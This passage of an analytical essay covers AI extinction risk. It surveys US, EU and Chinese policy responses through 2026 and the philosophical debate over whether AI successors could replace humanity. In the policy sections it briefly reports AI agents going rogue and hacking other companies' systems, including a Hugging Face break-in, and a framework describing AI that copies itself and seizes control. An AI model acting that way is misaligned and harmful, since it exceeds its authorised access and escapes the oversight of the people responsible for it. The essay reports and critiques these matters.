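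The European Union followed a similar course. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In July 2025, experts appointed by the Commission completed a code of practice that companies can use to show compliance. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired one of the code's working groups. His appointment suggests that people worried about extinction influenced the wording, although he was one of several chairs, and companies, governments and campaign groups commented on drafts.

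Here is how these measures compare with a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026:

| Measure | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Critical harm" | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes |
| SB 53 (enacted 2025) | "Catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
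| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; four named risks, with no number of deaths |
| Sanders–Casar bill (proposed 2026) | "Artificial superintelligence" | Exceeds human cognitive ability, or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

The main advantage of a threshold is that people can apply it without first agreeing about superintelligence. An inspector can check whether a company has published its plan, tested whether its model can help with weapons, and reported an incident on time. A legislator who thinks extinction is absurd can still vote for SB 53 to prevent an AI from helping a terrorist kill 60 people. The threshold of more than 50 deaths also covers extinction.

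A threshold of 50 deaths imposes the same duties whether a disaster would kill 50 people or eight billion. Supporters' argument that the size of the loss makes extinction a special case therefore has no effect on what the law requires above that threshold. The penalty is also designed for ordinary offences. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which might persuade a company to file a report but can't compensate for an irreversible event. For extinction, only the parts of a law that work beforehand matter, and SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Companies that sign the European code promise not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, but they write the criteria for what is acceptable.

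The words "single incident" also exclude catastrophes that develop slowly. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, for example, may include no single event in which a model kills 50 people. The European definition fits this case better because it includes harmful effects on "society as a whole", though these are far harder to measure.

### Security and competitiveness

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. It had dropped the word "safety" from the title before Donald Trump won the American election. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. J.D. Vance, the American vice president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About sixty countries, including China, signed a closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain did not, and the British government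 complained that the statement contained too little about national security.

Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Ministers had dropped some present harms, but the institute kept testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, so the new name is weaker evidence of a retreat from extinction risk than it might seem. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Constantin notes that the American institute's former head of safety was Paul Christiano, who later supported Coxon's warning.

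Competition with China influenced American policy much more than extinction did. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed reporting duties on the developers of the largest models. *Winning the Race* (2025), his administration's AI plan, opens with Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

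Even so, the administration later restored part of what it had abolished. On 5 May 2026 it announced that several leading developers had agreed to let the renamed center examine their models before release, according to a briefing by the consultancy EY. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for such reviews. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the order also set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse and gave federal agencies new instructions for defending their systems. EY adds that the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies worried that it would hold back innovation. These measures came months before Coxon's post, and the order's contents suggest that hacking was the main concern. A government can evidently reject the extinction framing and still want to see a powerful model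 before its release, but a voluntary review gives officials no power to stop a company that declines to take part.

### Briefings for British lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group, has warned British politicians directly about the risk of extinction from AI. On its website, it quotes the 2023 statement and concludes that countries must prevent superintelligence from being created "by anyone, anywhere". In May 2025 the group published an account of its meetings since late 2024 with more than 70 parliamentarians, including MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures. By December 2025 it listed more than 100 British politicians as supporters.

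This is the campaign's own data. Politicians who agree to meet a group that warns about AI may be more worried than those who don't reply, and the two Houses at Westminster alone have more than 1,400 members. Still, the list shows that many politicians will sign a statement that mentions extinction.

The politicians signed a statement milder than what ControlAI wants. In it, they recall the warning about extinction, describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. The Labour Party had made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, before most of the briefings. A politician could sign out of fear of human extinction, concern for national security or a wish to see the manifesto carried out. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary whom ControlAI quotes, first discusses how technology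 changes the balance of power and then says that the risks could be "catastrophic—even existential".

### Washington in September 2026

Coxon's resignation on 8 September gave American politicians a reason to talk about extinction, but some had started earlier. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reported on 3 September that the Vermont senator was considering a ban, so Coxon's post can't have given him the idea. The article quotes a complaint that the future of humanity is in the hands of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". In June Sanders had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. His opposition to concentrated wealth could account for much of his interest in AI.

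The day after the post, Sanders announced a briefing for senators of both parties on AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). It took place in private the following week. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*), so the senators were due to hear about a real break-in as well as predictions. Sanders also spoke at a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington, as did Steve Bannon (AFP, 2026, *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment*).

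Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares these to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

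Unlike SB 53, the bill would stop developers before the disaster, but its definition is hard to apply. "Exceeds human cognitive ability" could mean the ability of an average person or of the best experts, at one task or at nearly all of them, and on a loose reading developers may already have broken the law. The other half of the definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, describes the right danger, but no inspector could safely test for it by letting a model try. Officials would have to rely on substitutes such as computing power or skill at hacking, and would again have to argue about thresholds. Because violators could go to prison, a court would also want to know exactly what the law prohibited.

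Cappelletti writes that the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, and that Congress had so far done little about AI. Less sweeping proposals had broader support. Ted Cruz was drafting a bill on the "catastrophic risks" of AI with the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). During the dispute over SB 1047, Cruz had said that regulation would put America behind China. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and testing were in place.

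Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) attributes the lawmakers' demands to the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger, but notes that AI agents had already gone rogue and hacked outside systems. The effects of the warnings and the hacks are hard to separate because they came together. The record is clearer for Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who wrote to demand details of the Hugging Face hack and could have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The coming elections mattered too. Cappelletti writes that possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans, and Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

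The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warnings on 10 September. He told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, and that people's fears had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with the government could limit the harm. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) also describes his part in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. He had helped lead talks over the extra safeguards the company wanted on military uses of its models, and after they failed the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain. So he had reasons to distrust a warning from Anthropic's staff. He suggested why people might be afraid but didn't address whether an AI could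 escape control.

Trump said the same day that he had no concerns about extinction. His priority was staying ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) also reports that he attacked Dario Amodei, who had just urged AI companies to slow down.

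### The White House Accord

Fifteen days later, Trump and the leaders of the big AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as designed, and to try to stop their tools from hacking other systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was weighing whether to make the framework binding.

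Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Trump called on to speak to reporters, said the companies had also agreed to develop "robust internal controls" for their AI systems, according to The Straits Times. An outside auditor can check whether a current model behaves as its designers intended, which is useful evidence about the loss-of-control argument. But nobody can audit a superintelligence before it exists, and an audit prevents a disaster only if someone is required to act on a bad result.

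The extinction warnings added to the pressure on Trump for an accord, though he said he didn't believe them. But the accord's promise about hacking closely matches incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, in which their agents broke into other companies' systems. Local opposition to data centres was also threatening Republicans in the midterm elections on 3 November, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The accord let Trump show concern while supporting faster construction of data centres. The incidents and the elections could have led to much the same document without any talk of extinction, though perhaps not so soon.

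Trump did adopt the vocabulary of the warnings. On the day of the accord, he told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the usage spreads, voters may find calls to ban superintelligence odd, since the word would also describe the software that helps them with government forms.

### China and other governments

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI, though usually as one danger among several. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that lists as a future risk AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Two months later, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement addresses one way AI could contribute to a catastrophe, and it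 didn't require either leader to accept an estimate of the probability of extinction.

Rivalry shaped the Chinese response in September 2026 as well. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI was "the main battleground for global technological competition" and that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. He named two American models as dangers to China's infrastructure because of their hacking abilities. His concern was American AI rather than AI in general. Trump claimed that Xi had said China would do nothing to hinder AI. Each side could cite the other as a reason to continue, an obstacle for the argument that both share an interest in survival. AI safety was nonetheless expected to be central to Xi's talks with Trump at the White House that month. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons.

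Other governments mostly asked for international rules. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union did so in the week of Coxon's post. The UN Security Council planned a meeting on AI, and Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, spoke of "unprecedented risks". Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safety, while developing countries asked for a bigger say in AI's future. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that even the heads of technology companies urged the UN to act. The warnings probably influenced the timing of some of this, but many of these governments have long had an interest in international rules, because without them they have little power over American and Chinese companies.

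### Whether stories about risk shape institutions

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that stories about the future of AI affect which policies officials regard as possible. They use the concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and publicly expressed vision of a desirable future that science and technology would help bring about. Such a vision can sustain itself once governments act on it, because investments have to produce returns and leaders have to keep their promises.

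Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps by reading one text from each: MIRI's *The Problem* for people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for "accelerationists" who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute's research philosophy for critics who focus on present harms. For each text they ask what future it describes, who wins and loses, what part technology plays, and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three camps treat AI's course as largely fixed and so narrow the debate. Those who fear extinction want centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics think the harms are too deep-rooted for reform to fix. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer pragmatic rules that don't depend on any of these predictions.

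Three manifestos are evidence of what campaigners hope for, but not of what officials did after reading them, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say only that the stories have the "potential" to enter policy. The charge that these stories treat the future as fixed also doesn't describe MIRI well. MIRI predicts extinction if companies build superintelligence, but it asks governments for an off switch because it thinks they can still prevent this. Likewise, Oldenburg and Papyshev credit the critics with influencing the AI Act, which suggests that the critics did not think regulation was futile.

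Policy has been more mixed than their account suggests. SB 1047 began with campaigners who feared extinction, yet it would have left private companies in charge of developing AI, subject to safety duties. European officials regulate both discrimination and loss of control under the AI Act. Klippenstein (2026) argues in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* that American security agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats, which fits a government more interested in cyberattacks than in superintelligence.

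It is also easy to overestimate a story's influence when its believers know powerful people. Bareis and colleagues call Elon Musk's alliance with Trump perhaps the most striking case of extinction thinking meeting political power, and add that the ties between Vance, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel helped move such thinking to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen wrote the accelerationist manifesto, Vance spoke in Paris about opportunity, and Trump called the danger a hoax. A better test of influence would compare drafts of a law to see which clauses appeared after officials met people who fear extinction, and which survived after companies objected. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would be a good clause to trace.

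## The argument that AI successors could matter as much as we do

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, apparently did not share the assumption of people who campaign against human extinction that it would be a disaster whatever came after us. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes the exchange from Business Insider, which said the disagreement over AI had apparently ended their friendship.

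Successionists hold that AI systems could acceptably replace humanity as the main bearers of civilization, at least under some conditions. The strongest case for this view rests on what makes a life valuable:

1. How much a being matters morally does not depend on its species or its material.
2. Future AIs could have lives at least as valuable as ours.
3. The resources that sustain humans could sustain more such lives, or better ones.
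4. Nothing else of moral weight would be lost if humans gave way to these AIs.

A world in which such AIs replaced us could therefore be at least as good as one in which we survived, and perhaps much better.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. If a friend turned out to have silicon chips instead of neurons, but felt pain and grief as we do, few of us would think it was all right to torture her. Together, the first three premises show that AIs could be a valuable addition to the world. The case for AIs replacing humans, instead of living alongside them, depends on the fourth.

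### From a better world to a duty

The argument compares two worlds but doesn't yet establish what anyone should do. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) adds that step. He argues that if we can make the lives of those who come after us much better, and the sacrifice is a "comparatively low cost", we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.

Most people already accept a negative version of this principle, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by leaving future generations much worse off. But we can't base that duty on harm to particular people in 2200, because our energy policy affects who meets whom, and so which people will exist. It must be a duty not to choose a worse future over a better one. Shiller sees no good reason why that duty should forbid us to lower future well-being but never require us to raise it.

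Shiller also argues that human lives are far from the best possible. We grow old and ill, give in to temptations that harm us, and treat each other cruelly. If engineers can build minds without these defects, he thinks "the good and decent thing" is to let our successors be artificial. Some people think a life without defects would be shallow, since overcoming obstacles is part of what makes a life good. Shiller answers that designers could include whatever obstacles improve a life, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery.

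The argument for replacing ourselves depends heavily on doing so at "comparatively low cost". Shiller says the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny. But people who want human grandchildren would still lose something important. If most people feel this way, the cost isn't low, and the principle no longer supports replacing ourselves.

Shiller also mentions a stronger thesis, that we should replace all animal life on Earth with artificial creatures, and finds it about as plausible. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument is flawed. He says sceptics may treat the whole argument as a *reductio*, which shows that at least one assumption is false because the assumptions together lead to an absurd conclusion.

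Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) are more cautious in *Human Extinction and AI*. They think that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" and that we should try to survive. But if runaway climate change or an incurable virus were about to kill everyone, they would want artificial successors to preserve some of that value. They imagine humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, as a robot companion learns to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Since nobody could build billions of these robots, someone would have to decide whom to copy, and Lavazza and Vilaça would leave much of that decision to an algorithm.

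In a reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler calls the plan to create AI successors an insurance policy, and asks whether the money would be better spent on preventing extinction. The plan also offers poor protection against the threat from AI itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with the plan. Erler answers that a network strong enough to do that should be able to protect us too.

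Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, wants people to decide which posthuman intelligences would "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He calls such an intelligence a "worthy successor". His two main criteria are that it is conscious and keeps developing new abilities and forms of life. He and the journalist Robert Wright also discuss successions to avoid in *AI After Us* (2026).

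Faggella's second criterion needs some limit, because growth isn't always good. The essay *Alignment and succession* warns against defining value by a single quantity such as complexity, since random noise is extremely complex. One reader defended Faggella by saying he means a flourishing variety of living things, not a number to maximise. This ideal is more attractive but much harder to test an AI for.

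The same essay distinguishes two things successionists might want: for AIs to make the decisions, and for AIs to be the beings whose experiences give the world its value. Faggella's question about who should steer is mainly about decisions, whereas Shiller's argument is about experiences. One could happen without the other, since wise but unconscious machines might govern a world full of happy humans.

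### Killing, childlessness and merging

AIs could replace us by killing us, by outliving us after we choose to stop having children, or by gradually merging with us. The argument from value supports some of these more than others.

If only the value of the outcome mattered, an AI that killed eight billion people painlessly and then created eight trillion happy minds would have done well. Hardly anyone accepts this, and Shiller rules out force. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back if a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens were coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. He thinks this wouldn't be speciesist, any more than it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. The aliens would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property.

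A successionist can agree that the killing would be wrong and still think the resulting world would be good, much as someone can condemn a conquest and admire the civilization that grew out of it. But as Alexander says, aliens who would kill us are not as superior to us as they think, which is a reason to doubt that they would build a good world.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns argues from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She thinks only the last two count, because only people who exist can have complaints. On her view, extinction would therefore wrong no one if everyone freely chose not to have children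 and nobody suffered as a result.

The trauma might be hard for the last humans to avoid. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do, from cancer research to writing novels, matters to us partly because we expect other people to live after us. Danaher suggests in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings could provide this "collective afterlife". If he is right, the last humans might still find their work worth doing.

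Consent is a bigger problem. No one can make the decision not to have children for everyone else, and Shiller thinks a right to reproductive autonomy may protect people who continue to have them. If just one person in a hundred belonged to communities that maintained their numbers, about 80 million humans would remain. Extinction by free choice would therefore require near-unanimity over several generations. Extinction could happen more easily if AIs bought so much land and energy that people couldn't afford to raise children, but people would hardly be choosing it freely.

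Gradual merging raises the fewest moral objections, because the people who exist at the start may still exist at the end. Erler calls this a "benign" form of extinction, in which the species disappears but its members do not. Alexander doubts that it will happen, because we have never merged with our cars or laptops, and joining a mind to an AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's. A merged mind would also soon be worse than AI alone. For about ten years after a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

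### Whether AI successors would be conscious

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a society of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and calls it a "Disneyland without children". If our successors would not be conscious, the second premise is false.

Shiller assumes that AIs can be conscious and briefly gives a reason in a footnote. If neurons control everything we do, and engineers can build artificial parts that do the same work, then engineers should be able to build something that behaves exactly as we do. We already treat similar behaviour with similar causes as evidence that other animals have experiences. But the argument applies best to machines that copy the brain closely, and our successors may be very different. Alexander points out that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

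Testing is difficult too. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed asking a machine whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical self, and seeing how it handles ideas such as reincarnation. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. These models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about souls and selves, so their fluent answers are weak evidence of experience.

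Lavazza and Vilaça think that unconscious successors would still be worth having because they might treat one another well, preserve human knowledge, and perhaps even restart biological life from its chemical components. Erler is not convinced, and thinks few of us would want to live many more years as a kind of sleepwalker who, without being aware of it, played superb chess or finished an ambitious novel that no one would ever read. The possibility of restarting life is a better reason to want such successors, but it makes them valuable mainly as caretakers for conscious beings who might come later.

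Since we can't be sure whether AIs would be conscious, a successionist might appeal to expected value. Suppose the AI world would be *k* times as good as the human one if the AIs were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't. Replacement then has the higher expected value whenever the probability of consciousness is above 1/*k*. If the AI world would be a thousand times as good, a probability of just over 0.1 percent is enough. This argument resembles Pascal's mugging, since anyone who can describe a good enough future could use it to justify staking everything on that future.

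Even someone who accepts such calculations should usually wait. We can't undo a mistaken replacement, whereas a century spent studying consciousness would take up very little of a future that might last for millions of years. Faggella's interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Anyone who agrees with that has a strong reason to find out first whether the AIs are conscious.

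### Whether their lives would be good

A conscious AI might still make poor use of the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail, because those values have many parts and losing one can ruin the whole. A civilization that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Yudkowsky compares this to dialling a phone number with one of its ten digits wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend.

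*Alignment and succession* makes a similar point with a forest. Someone offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever you like about it. When you say you like the smell, the insects and the rustling leaves, he promises to add those. You might well suspect that he would still leave out something you couldn't name. One reader objected that a real improvement would look nothing like this. It might have trees as tall as redwoods with gardens in their branches, ponds full of life, and no mosquitoes. Many people would be glad to see such a forest, even if it replaced a poorer one.

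The reader's reply is persuasive against anyone who thinks that only the forest we have could be good. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, because someone who knew what people love about forests designed the better one, and random changes would hardly ever produce it. So the fragility of value shows only that we are unlikely to get good successors by accident, not that they are impossible.

Perhaps human values are less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. Alexander notes that even a machine built to make paperclips would study physics, because doing so would help it make more. Curiosity may therefore arise in almost any intelligent system. A love of music seems less likely to arise, since in humans it may be a by-product of how our brains happen to work.

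Years before he backed Coxon's warning, Paul Christiano wrote an essay asking when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what we want, would be morally valuable. He distinguished whether an AI is a moral patient, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, from whether it would be a good successor, meaning that we should be glad for it to shape the future. People tend to confuse these questions. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips is conscious and feels deep satisfaction with every paperclip. It would be wrong to torture it, but it would be a poor successor if it turned the galaxy into paperclips, because the result would contain only one contented mind.

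Successionists who say that AIs will have feelings too answer only the first of Christiano's questions. To answer the second, they would need to know what the AI would do with its power and how many other beings it would create. Alexander also wants any AI civilization to contain many distinct individuals, and he isn't sure whether many cooperating AIs would be more like a nation or a single mind.

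### More lives, better lives and room for humans

Shiller argues that artificial creatures could make better use of the Earth, because humans need farmland, housing and a great deal of property. This isn't obviously true, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a leading AI chip uses today, although a whole person needs much more. But engineers can improve chips much faster than evolution can improve brains, so the claim may become true.

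The premise also assumes that adding good lives makes the world better. Many philosophers find it intuitive that creating happy people is neutral, though making existing people happy is good. On this view, a trillion happy AIs would be no better than none, and we would have no reason to let them replace us. Most participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments thought it good to create happy people, so the view may be less intuitive to the public. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, also dispute the assumption that people who might never exist have no claim to be brought into existence.

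Neutrality also creates a problem for opponents of succession. If happy AIs add no value by existing, then happy humans who might live in the year 3000 add none either, so their absence is no objection to childlessness. Nor does neutrality refute all of the third premise. Even people who see no reason to create anyone often think that if we are going to create someone, we should choose the better life. For example, a couple who can conceive a healthier child by waiting a month has a reason to wait. Shiller can apply the same reasoning to the choice between human and artificial children.

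Coexistence is a more serious problem for the successionist, even one who thinks that every additional life counts. Suppose AIs get *k* times as much value from a given amount of resources as humans do, and humans keep a fraction *f* of everything. Compared with a world that contained only AIs, this world loses

*f* × (1 − 1/*k*)

of its value. If AIs are ten times as efficient and humans keep 1 percent, the loss is 0.9 percent. However efficient the AIs become, it can never be more than *f*. If AIs spread through the galaxy and humans kept the Earth, *f* would be almost nothing. Anyone who thinks human survival has even a little value of its own should prefer to keep us.

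Shiller comes close to conceding this when he answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He says we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. His argument then supports a much smaller human population, but not our extinction. One reader of a post against successionism proposed leaving humanity more. People with ordinary values would get everything within a billion light years, and those who want to maximise impartial value would get the rest of the reachable universe.

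Someone would have to enforce such a division. If AIs were far more powerful than us, human territory would last only as long as they chose to respect it, so we would be safe but disempowered. Anyone who cares about self-government would reject this, though it might satisfy people who care mainly about good lives.

### The value of humanity itself

The fourth premise is that nothing matters beyond the number of good lives. Frick (2017) rejects this in *On the survival of humanity*. He compares a future in which trillions of happy people live at the same time and then humanity dies out with one in which the same number live over a very long period. If the reason for preserving humanity were the number of happy lives, neither future would be better. Frick thinks humanity's long survival matters in its own right because humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake,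 as a great work of art is. In his view, the right response to something with final value is to cherish and protect it, which doesn't require making more of it.

Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is more like a forest than the Great Sphinx. We can preserve the Sphinx without building another, but trees die, so preserving a forest means planting new ones. Likewise, we can't preserve humanity without creating new people, unless humanity is something other than the humans who make it up.

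Frick says humanity is special because of its capacity for language, rational thought, morality, art and science, along with its sense of history. AIs might have all of these. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity consists of such capacities, it could continue without any humans. In that case, Frick's argument may not protect us.

Frick could resist this in two ways. One comes from his example of a human species in which each generation starts with no knowledge of the ones before it. He says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost, so continuity seems to matter as well as capacities. AIs that knew nothing of Homer or Hiroshima would not continue humanity, however clever they were, though AIs that carried on our traditions might.

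The other is closer to the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of conservatism, which Frick cites. Cohen held that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. A museum that could swap a Rembrandt for a slightly finer painting has some reason to keep the Rembrandt. If humanity is valuable in this way, even worthy successors would not fully make up for its loss. A replacement may still be so much better that it outweighs the loss, but we don't have to choose between humanity and its successors as long as they can coexist.

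The philosopher Toby Handfield expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening human extinction. He thinks the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery bases her opposition on such attachments in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers. She would not sterilize or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder people could replace them, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently.

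The comparison is easiest to accept when it involves force. Sterilizing your sister is wrong no matter who would replace her children, but that doesn't mean you could complain if she chose not to have any. Panickssery's more revealing claim is that she would accept a very gradual improvement of humanity if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. Chimpanzees might welcome such a slow change into something like us. But they would have no reason to be glad if llamas they had raised for meat became wise and kind, peacefully sterilized them and took over the planet.

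Love for one's family is normally a reason only for the person who feels it. Panickssery doesn't expect other people to prefer her relatives to their own. But everyone now deciding whether to build AI successors is human, so they all share the reason. Shiller's impartial principle requires each of them to set it aside.

Several readers answered that we shouldn't necessarily endorse a preference just because it is inborn. One said he had an inborn urge to hurt people who opposed him and worked hard to suppress it. Another replied that this urge conflicts with other things we want, whereas we can keep our love for our own kind. The first reader disagreed, since favouring humans might also conflict with his wish for as much joy as possible, whoever feels it.

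In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to our own species. He argues that the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important, but that human beings are important *to us*. On his account, if we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are, because the fact that they are human is reason enough.

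A successionist can accept all of this about the universe. The first premise rests only on the idea that if pain and joy matter to us because of how they feel, it is odd to care less about them in a being made of silicon. But Williams can reply that concern for pain and joy is only one of our values, and concern for human beings as such is another. If the successionist gives up concern for human beings because it has no further justification, Williams can ask what further justification there is for concern about pain and joy.

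Shiller thinks attachment to our species resembles other well-known biases, such as those in favour of our own sex or race. Williams argues that it differs from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, he says, they rarely thought "he's black" was a sufficient reason, so they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans don't depend on such excuses. The philosopher Julian Savulescu finds the two prejudices more alike than Williams does, and also objects that species membership is morally arbitrary. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams on both points.

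The human prejudice could still be unjust even if no one makes false excuses for it. A man who admitted he had no reason to favour his own race, but favoured it anyway, would still treat other people unjustly.

Williams tests his view by imagining that aliens arrive who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They find that too much human self-assertion causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people collaborate and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams then supposes that the aliens, who know our history well, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Collaborators who believe in purely impartial principles might have to agree, and if they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their hesitation wasn't another selfish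 prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

The question is a powerful challenge to people who think they have no loyalties, but it proves less as an argument, since nationalists put the same question to citizens who refuse to support an unjust war. Williams knows that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty. He also observes that people tend to disapprove of such loyalty in dominant groups and to sympathise with it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans are now the dominant group on Earth. If AIs became far more powerful than we are, we would be the subordinate group, and our loyalty to one another would look more like a wish to survive than like pride.

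Loyalty also has limits within a family. You may save your own drowning child before a stranger's, but you may not take a stranger's kidney to save your child. By the same standard, humans may decline to give up their future for AIs, but they may not torture or enslave conscious AIs. Williams would probably have agreed that we must take such beings seriously. He says anyone who thought the arrival of his aliens raised only the question of how we should treat *them* would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

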